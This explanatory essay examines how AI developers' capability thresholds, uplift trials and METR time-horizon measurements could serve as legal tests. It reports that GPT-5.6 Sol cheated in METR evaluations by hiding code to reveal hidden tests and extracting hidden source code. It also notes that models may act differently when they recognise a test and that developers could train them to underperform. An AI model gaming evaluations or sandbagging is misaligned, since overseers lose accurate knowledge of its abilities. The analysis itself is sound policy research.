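Besides the AI system, most of these thresholds refer to a person or group, such as a novice, a mid-career engineer or a company's entire research staff. Terms such as "severe" also require a judgement about harm.

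Anthropic's column has no threshold for hacking, which affects the policy's legal usefulness. A model could reach OpenAI's highest level for hacking without crossing any threshold in Anthropic's policy, which covers only the most extreme harms. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify but still finds the omission odd.

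### From a sentence to a verdict

Anthropic applied the lower weapons threshold to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy did not define "significantly help" by a success rate or a multiple, so the testers needed measurable substitutes.

Developers started with written and automated tests of the knowledge and problem-solving skills that a weapon-maker would need. Such tests are cheap, and another laboratory can repeat them. They are also indirect measures, because someone who gets excellent answers about laboratory work may still fail to carry it out. Specialists then tried to get dangerous advice from the model, a practice known in the industry as red-teaming, and judged how accurate and useful its answers were. Another panel might have judged them differently.

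The next step was an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do a task with the model than without it. Anthropic asked people to write, but not carry out, plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of the model without its safeguards. According to the model's system card (the report a developer publishes about a new model), the plans scored 25% on average without the model and 63% with it, or about 2.5 times as high.

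Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. It has kept these safeguards for later models of similar or greater ability.

The company always makes the final judgement. Under the current policy, Anthropic's experts draft a risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company, receive the result afterwards. Their approval is required only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already create.

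Anthropic once planned to choose its tests in advance. In October 2024 it began requiring itself to argue instead that each model is far enough from the threshold, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also dropped a rule that testers use compute equal to 1% of a model's training compute on elicitation. These changes were reasonable because the science is new, but they make Anthropic's conclusions harder for a regulator to verify, because an outsider can check a result against a test chosen beforehand but has to judge a new argument by how persuasive it is.

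Anthropic (2026) also reported problems in the first year of the earlier rules. Some of its tests had omitted basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of having underestimated its models was low. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

### The trial with 153 novices

A written plan leaves out the hardest part of the work, which takes place in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested that part directly. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together model the steps of producing a virus. They were randomly divided into one group that could use AI models and another that had the internet without them.

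The main measure of success was completing the core sequence of tasks. About four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) did so, compared with about five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

The AI group did, however, have a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

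The figure of 1.4 refers to the chance of passing a typical single task. The completion rates give a ratio of 0.79, in the other direction, but they refer to the chance of passing every task in the core sequence. So few people passed them all that the 0.79 ratio carries almost no information.

Whether these models gave "significant uplift" depends on what the word means:

| Meaning of "significant uplift" | What the trial supports |
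|---|---|
| Distinguishable from no help at all | Not shown, because the interval includes 1 |
| At least twice the success rate | Undecided, because the interval includes 2 |
| At least three times the success rate | Ruled out for a typical task, because the interval ends at 2.62 |

A developer could correctly report that a randomised trial found no statistically significant uplift, and a regulator could correctly reply that the same trial had not ruled out a doubling of the success rate. If a statute uses the word "significant" without giving a number, a court has to choose between the two interpretations.

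The trial was also too small to provide much information about the main measure. On a standard calculation, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI had raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 23%. A rarely completed sequence is a poor basis for a threshold, because testers need hundreds or thousands of volunteers to detect a moderate change. Hong and colleagues learned more from the individual tasks, but someone who passes one of them is still far from being able to make a weapon.

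Hong and colleagues' finding is also limited to the models of mid-2025, and companies have released several generations since. Recruiting novices, training them in laboratory safety and watching them work takes months, so by the time such a trial ends, developers will usually have replaced the models it tested. This delay is a serious defect in a test that must produce a result before release.

### The comparison group

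An uplift result is a ratio, so it depends as much on the people without the model as on the people with it. Suppose 18% of novices succeed at some task with a new model. The result could then look like this, with invented figures:

| Tools allowed to the comparison group | Success without the new model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines and textbooks of 2021 | 5% | 3.6 times |
| The same, plus the best AI models of 2023 | 8% | 2.25 times |
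| Anything the public could use in 2026 | 12% | 1.5 times |

If the law set the threshold at twice the comparison group's success rate, the same model would exceed it when compared with the first two groups but not the third.

Companies choose different baselines. OpenAI's 2025 framework used the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for biological and chemical weapons, and its researchers' situation in 2024 as the baseline for AI research. Anthropic's baseline for its threshold on new weapons is a world with only "the best AI models as of 2023". Anthropic states no baseline year for the lower threshold. The comparison group in the trial by Hong and colleagues had the internet of 2025.

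A fixed early baseline, such as 2021 or 2023, lets testers measure the total increase in what novices can do with AI. If testers instead compare each model with whatever the public can already use, every new release adds only a little, and a series of small steps can greatly increase what novices can do without any model reaching the threshold.

A fixed baseline becomes harder to recreate every year. Search engines now show AI-written answers, websites contain AI-written instructions, and volunteers have spent years learning to use chatbots. A tester could block AI tools and supply an archived copy of the web, but could not find young science graduates with the same habits as those of 2021. Comparing a new model with current public tools is easier, but it measures only how much that release adds to them. Legislators would have to decide which comparison they mean.

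### "Cannot rule out"

The verdict on Claude Opus 4 has since become common, and OpenAI applied the same reasoning to hacking in 2026. In February it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it classified as High for cybersecurity. The system card described the classification as a precaution. Reuters reported that on 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its tightened controls. On 1 September, in its post *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first Critical model, and two days later it began a limited release. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities.

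OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a firm classification in 25 days. Companies can sometimes resolve such doubts about hacking because testers can let a model attack computers set up for the purpose, and a successful attack proves the ability. Nobody can responsibly run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, so doubts about models' biological weapons capabilities are likely to last longer.

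Treating a threshold as crossed when testing leaves doubt works like the rebuttable presumption in the EU's compute rule. It also gives the company a reason to test thoroughly, since weak tests cannot rule out a crossing. This incentive depends on the company choosing to treat doubt this way, and no outsider compels it to.

Anthropic has responded differently to similar uncertainty about two thresholds. It treated its biology threshold as crossed, but in February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research. It admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It did publish a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, which covers much of what crossing the threshold would have required.

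A developer can also change a threshold shortly before judging a model against it. On 26 May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its CB-2 threshold, which covers new chemical and biological weapons. Two weeks later, in June, it reported that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in this field, but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold.

The February wording, in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), covered AI that could "significantly help threat actors", such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. By that standard, the finding about Mythos 5 suggests that the model was over the threshold. However, the old wording also required weapons with the potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while the new wording requires only comparable damage. Mythos 5 may have been under both thresholds. Anthropic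 says it changed the wording to match the threat it is concerned about more closely, and that may well be right. But a legislator would hardly let a regulated company rewrite a limit two weeks before announcing that its product complied with it.

### Anthropic's line for AI research

The threshold for automated AI research has moved further than any other. Anthropic worries that AI which speeds up its own development could bring all the other dangers sooner, before anyone has prepared for them. Its definition has changed repeatedly:

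| Date | What counts as crossing |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Fully automating the work of an "entry-level, remote-only" researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speeding up progress |
| February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| July 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or doubling the pace of progress for reasons that plausibly include AI |

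Anthropic's original comparison, with a junior remote employee, is the easiest to picture. The current policy no longer includes it, and the remaining human comparison, with the entire research staff, is a far higher bar. An AI system could do everything a new employee does and still fall well short of it.

The alternative test concerns the pace of progress, which Anthropic clarified in April 2026 to mean how fast AI abilities improve, rather than how productive its researchers are. In its example, computing power triples in a year and training methods become three times as efficient, for an effective gain of 9 times. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, which requires a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

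Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends on whether it measures productivity or progress. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Even after a large discount for over-optimism, that estimate would exceed a twofold threshold for productivity. Measured progress had risen by much less.

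In July Anthropic added that the overall pace of progress must double. It would not count the threshold as crossed if AI greatly sped up the work but other sources of progress declined enough to keep the overall pace constant. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In 2026, whether Anthropic's models had crossed a capability threshold became a close call. In August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. By then its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to separate them, as rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains. The company had to rely on broader evidence, such as staff opinion and the trend in its models' scores.

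METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research with access to internal data and staff. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI.

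An estimate of 1.9 with an interval that wide cannot show whether the speed-up has reached the threshold of 2. Measurement error in the speed-up turned out to be a bigger obstacle than determining whether AI caused it, though causation sounds like the hardest part of the test.

The choice of baseline also matters, because an early, slow period makes the threshold easy to cross. The February version compared progress with 2018–2024. The July version rules out such a baseline by requiring twice the fastest pace that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without major help from AI, and twice the pace it would otherwise expect. Suppose an index of ability rose by 8 points a year until 2024, by 15 a year until late 2025 and by 28 a year after that. The latest pace is 3.5 times the first and less than 1.9 times the second.

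### One threshold, several verdicts

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but called it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the company seemed to have crossed the threshold, based on her colleagues' findings and the wording of the policy.

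Anthropic changed its position within days. It first amended its prospectus, the document for investors ahead of its stock-market listing, to say that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, stated that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus again to say that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that these statements are compatible, because the system card concerns one model and the prospectus concerns the company's overall progress.

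They are compatible because the July wording lets the company "observe or expect" a doubling. A threshold that includes expectations can give a warning before harm occurs, as a safety policy needs to do. It would be a very weak legal test, because a regulator would have to prove what a company expected, and a competitor that had the same results but expected less progress from its own research would fall below the threshold.

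Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted a majority of the material that METR had found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions freely. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in reply that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster, which would increase the danger.

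That argument is reasonable when applied to publication, but a regulator would not need the information to be published, since courts and agencies often examine trade secrets in confidence. METR has shown that outsiders with enough access can reach a view on a threshold this vague, though it saw the data at Anthropic's invitation.

Crossing the threshold does not stop development. Anthropic's policy lists measures such as stronger security, close monitoring of internal AI use and outside review of heavily redacted risk reports. The company promises to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model. Before February 2026, it had committed to adequate safeguards regardless of what its competitors did. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that on 30 November the company postponed training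 its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the delay as voluntary and called for laws allowing regulators to block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

### How precisely companies commit themselves

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken mainly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the software company Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that followed the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

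Scores were particularly low on defining how much risk is acceptable, with every company below 25%. Stelling and colleagues found thresholds that relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. They also found many phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to important actions, including pausing development. They concluded that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

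The percentages call for some caution because scoring involves judgement, and Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Low marks also partly reflect how new AI safety is as a field, since nuclear engineers have had decades of accidents and near-accidents to learn from. The study dates from 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy. The new version defines the AI research threshold in much more detail. This makes it clearer what the company is arguing about, but the threshold is still not easy to measure.

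### How the law reaches these thresholds

Legislators in Europe and the United States have mostly let developers define their own capability thresholds. They use compute to decide which developers are covered, then impose duties tied to the frameworks those developers write.

In the EU, a developer of a model with systemic risk can show that it meets its duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under the code, the developer defines capability tiers for each serious risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The developer proposes the tiers, and the AI Office can question them.

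A tier defined as "significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds" would be measurable only if the company added a task, a comparison group, a multiple by which people using the model must outperform that group, and a rule for uncertain results. The AI Office could then ask another laboratory to repeat the test. Two companies could still set different multiples for the same danger and both have measurable tiers.

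California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. Stelling and colleagues note that the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. New York's amended RAISE Act takes a similar approach. SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk, which includes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from incidents such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, so the statute itself now uses a comparison with human experts.

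A duty to publish and follow a framework is easier to enforce than a threshold set by the state, because prosecutors need to prove only that the company broke its own commitments. But the duty also gives companies a reason to write vague commitments. Prosecutors can show that a company broke a promise to apply a named safeguard when novices' success rate doubles, but it is almost impossible to show that it broke a promise to consider appropriate measures. Companies can also change their commitments, as long as they publish the new version and explain the change.

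The framework that the law enforces may also be a different document from the company's best-known policy. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with statutes such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, who calls its compliance framework weaker and says it contains no binding provisions on models used internally. The danger from automated AI research would arise first in internal use.

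Most respondents to the survey by Schuett and colleagues agreed that companies should not set thresholds alone and should publicly disclose when they cross one. Publish-and-follow laws partly address disclosure but still let companies set thresholds alone.

Anthropic's research threshold is also hard to enforce because it depends on the company's own decision. Anthropic will consider the threshold met "if we determine" that one of the conditions holds. If a statute enforced that sentence as written, showing that progress had doubled would not be enough. A prosecutor would have to show that the company had reached that conclusion, or had in bad faith avoided reaching it.

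Securities law may offer a better means of enforcement. Once Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had met the threshold, the statement became subject to rules against misleading investors, which courts have long experience applying. Those rules protect investors against false statements about the threshold but do not limit what the model may do.

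## Task length measured in human working time

Developers' own thresholds mostly describe people whom a model could help or replace. METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's research threshold, instead measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled people's working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model normally finishes much sooner.

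A time horizon expressed in hours would be easy to write into a statute. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that investors and researchers already study METR's chart of time horizons closely, and that OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the highest score.

### How METR calculates a horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It has four steps.

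1. METR collects tasks that a computer program can mark as passed or failed, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task.
3. The model attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, and METR records how often it succeeds.
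4. METR fits a curve that predicts the success rate from the length of the task, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The geometric mean of two times is the square root of their product. If one engineer takes two hours and another takes eight, their geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5.

The curve is logistic, which means that it is S-shaped. It falls from nearly 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones, and it uses the logarithm of the length, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. The formula is

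p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve.

Suppose a model completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. A curve with h = 2 hours and β = 1 fits these results exactly. For a half-hour task, for example, t / h is 1/4, so p = 1 / 1.25, or 80%. The model's 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is half an hour. For any curve of this kind,

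80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

A model with the same two-hour horizon but a flatter curve, with β = 0.6, would complete about 70% of half-hour tasks and 30% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be only 12 minutes.

Some leading models' success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. In March 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. The model would be far over a legal limit of six hours if the limit were defined at 50% success, but far under it at 80%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores the idea that a model is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of work. If that were true, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 it is about a tenth, partly because the model occasionally fails very easy tasks.

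Statisticians also disagree about the 80% figures. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that they are wrong by a factor of about ten, and a statistician who does some work with METR accepted part of the reasoning. The 50% horizon is easier to estimate, but few legislators would say a system has mastered a task if it fails half the time.

### The readings so far

The table gives a selection of METR's 50% horizons.

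| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| OpenAI o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

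The growth is far larger than the measurement error. The lower bound of GPT-5's interval is 17 times the upper bound of GPT-4's. But GPT-5's interval contains the estimates for o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, so METR's figures are much better for distinguishing generations of models than for distinguishing rivals released a few months apart.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the latest intervals are so wide because METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the collection. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

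METR has also revised horizons for models that had not changed. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, dropped or rewrote some of the old ones, and changed the software that runs the tests. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, which would have moved it from below a three-hour limit to above it. METR attributes most of these changes in horizons to the new mix of tasks and to random variation between runs.

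In March METR removed a penalty on steep curves that it had mistakenly included when fitting the curves. The penalty had made every curve slightly too flat and raised the horizons of the strongest models. Removing it cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. The January figures in the table, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, predate this correction. A 20% cut would take a model from 26 hours to about 21, so a regulator with a 24-hour limit would have had to withdraw a finding that the model exceeded it.

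A fixed limit would also soon cover many models. According to METR's January figures, the leading horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. A model would reach a limit set at four times the current leading horizon in about 13 months at the slower rate and six months at the faster one.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids as cheating. In one case Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

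METR could score these runs in three ways. Suppose a statute banned models with a 50% horizon over 24 hours:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Estimate against a 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Under |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Over |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given | Over |

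The legal result would therefore depend on a scoring convention that the statute might not mention. If the regulator had to prove its case at the 95% level, the model's status would be unresolved whether METR applied its standard rule or left the runs out, because 24 hours lies inside both intervals. The wider interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

Counting runs in which the model cheated as failures fits a test of whether it can do the task as set, but probably understates the ability of a model that could have succeeded honestly. Leaving those runs out avoids guessing what the model would otherwise have done, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes seems wrong for a test of research ability, though less so for a law about hacking, since finding a flaw in a supposedly secure system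 is part of what such a law would be meant to detect.

Under a legal limit, METR's standard rule would also reward cheating, because a model that testers often catch cheating gets a lower time horizon. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also affect how often models cheat, so two honest laboratories could get different results for the same model. METR's reviewers check runs flagged by software or staff and decide which to score again, and a developer facing a ban could dispute each decision.

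METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. It also concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR could disregard the time horizon because it was advising on risk, but a regulator enforcing a limit in hours could do so only if the statute allowed other evidence.

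### The people METR times

A horizon also depends on who does the tasks by hand. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people METR pays to do them have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model but know little about the project beforehand. METR therefore compares them with new employees or freelancers, and thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert would need in a familiar job.

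If METR had hired engineers who worked twice as fast, every task length and every model's horizon would halve. A model with a 30-hour horizon would drop to 15 hours, below the imagined limit, with no change in what it could do. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* calls the existing group of testers very small and biased. A larger group would give steadier times, but legislators would still have to choose how skilled its members should be.

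Smaller conventions also affect the measured lengths. METR ignores failed attempts because people often fail for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the task. Counting ten hours of failure as evidence that a task takes more than ten hours would raise the measured lengths. Using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would give averages about 25% higher.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no usable human time for 29% of its 228 tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead. Measured times are scarcest for long tasks. METR has them for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, so the upper part of the scale rests mainly on estimates.

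Alexander Barry, who carried out the March analysis for METR, estimated that about 80% of single human attempts come within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of experts' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks recorded as longest are probably shorter than they appear, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Barry's rough correction would lower the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, though he could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

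### The shortage of long tasks

Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30. Any estimate of whether a model had passed a 24-hour limit would therefore depend heavily on the shape of a curve fitted to shorter tasks.

Better performance on short tasks can lower a model's measured horizon. When Barry changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, including those it had actually failed, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Without failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. A court would probably be reluctant to enforce a limit that a model could get under by performing better.

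A few tasks can also change the result. When Barry removed the roughly 15% of tasks that METR has published, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the model's advantage on the public tasks came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and the high scores seem legitimate. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

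Adding long tasks reduces the error. When METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But precise measurement near a legal limit would take far more tasks. If a model measured 20 hours, its developer could show that it was under 24 hours only if the upper end of the interval was no more than 1.2 times the estimate. METR's intervals have usually run from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate. If the error, measured on the logarithmic scale, is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, narrowing the interval that far would take about 14 times as many tasks, or roughly 3,300.

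Timing people on long tasks is also slow. To have four people attempt each of 100 40-hour tasks, a tester would have to pay for 16,000 hours of skilled work, about eight years of full-time work for one person. Developers would release stronger models in the meantime, and METR's trend suggests that testers would soon need longer tasks again.

More tasks would not make the hours comparable either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for AI models and compared this with the time humans took. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes but rose fairly steadily over the rest of the range. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to expect the same relationship for tasks longer than those in the current collection. A limit of 100 hours might be only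 slightly harder to reach than one of 30 hours, or much harder.

### The same hours in different work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas people's jobs often involve talking to colleagues, working out what a client wants, or producing something whose quality is a matter of opinion. METR found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is marked automatically.

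OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at its internal research work. From March to October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A METR-style curve fitted to the October figures would cross 50% at a little over two hours, if 2.8 and 5.7 hours represent the two groups. By METR's standard rule, Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours in June, about five times as long.

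In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of the real research tasks AI can do, and that the overstatement is growing. His evidence is a good reason not to read METR's hours as hours of ordinary work. It is a weaker reason to correct METR's measurements, because OpenAI estimated how long its tasks would take and used a different mix of tasks.

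The differences between fields are larger still. In follow-up work, METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that require a model to read a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. The UK's AI Security Institute also tracks hacking ability by how long the tasks would take a human expert. Its tasks cover a narrower kind of work than METR's, so a limit suited to one measure could be much too high or too low for the other. A statute that specified only "24 hours of human work" would let the tester choose the field.

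METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities in the rest of its title as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added open-ended tasks and far longer tasks to its tests. Models continued to improve exponentially in some areas but were weaker where the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI tests, its staff found none of the designs useful. Tasks that require judgement are closer to the work a law on automated research would cover, but people have to mark them, so another panel might reach a different result.

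### What METR uses the measure for

Thomas Kwa of METR, who helped devise the time horizon, wrote in January that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5 (METR, 2026). He explained that its main purpose was to estimate how fast horizons grow over several years. He thought the exact figure for any one model mattered much less, and saw little sense in caring whether a model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

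Kwa also warned against reading a horizon as the length of work that people can safely hand over to an AI system. Some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. Measuring a horizon at 99% success would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty. He added that it is unclear what a horizon of months or years would mean, because most long projects involve continuing exchange with a person and METR's tasks do not.

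When METR assesses a model's danger, it uses the horizon alongside other evidence. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. It also considered whether OpenAI had changed how it built and trained the model in ways that affected the risk, and concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessor. An official could likewise use a horizon to decide which models to examine more closely, since an error of a factor of two matters less when the consequence is further inquiry than when it is a ban.

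### What a regulator would have to fix in advance

A regulator that wanted to use a time horizon as a legal test would have to settle at least these points before any developer submitted a model:

- the field of work, and a collection of secret tasks that extends well beyond the limit on either side
- the skill and experience of the people timed, whether they may use AI tools themselves, and how to treat their failed attempts
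- the success rate, the formula for the curve, and the version of both that applies to each model
- what counts as cheating, who decides, and how to score it
- the harness and computing budget the model gets, since these can change its score
- who loses when the interval includes the limit

Writing the formula into law would make results repeatable, but it could also make a mistake binding. METR found an error in its curve fitting a year after it introduced the method. A regulator could keep the power to correct errors and apply each correction only to later decisions, though two identical models might then get different results.

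Keeping the test tasks and their topics secret would need particular care. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's older collection had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long and that their topics were public, so a developer could have raised a model's score by training it on similar problems.

Developers now want high time horizons, which impress customers and investors. A legal limit would probably reverse this incentive. A developer facing a ban above 24 hours could supply a poorly adapted harness or train the model to do badly on long tasks, so testers would need time to improve the set-up themselves.

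METR's present arrangements are not designed for enforcement. METR chooses which models to test, and its chart omits some prominent releases. An evaluation normally takes at least one to two weeks, which is fast enough for a decision before release. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood this review as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions because of it. Still, OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A public authority would need the right to test every covered model and to act on the results without the developer's consent.

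## Benchmarks with human scores and definitions of AGI

METR times people on its tasks and uses those times to grade AI systems. Other testers give people and AI systems the same tasks and compare their scores, which seems the simplest way to check whether a system "matches humans". But the human score depends partly on how the testers produce it, and changing the method can affect the comparison more than replacing one AI model with another.

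The ARC-AGI puzzles are a good example of this because their developer, the ARC Prize Foundation, has tested hundreds of people on them. The foundation is a non-profit that tracks progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which broadly means AI as versatile as a person. It looks for puzzles that untrained people can solve but AI systems can't.

### ARC-AGI-2: a human score of 100% or 60%

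In the second version, which came out in March 2025, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid.

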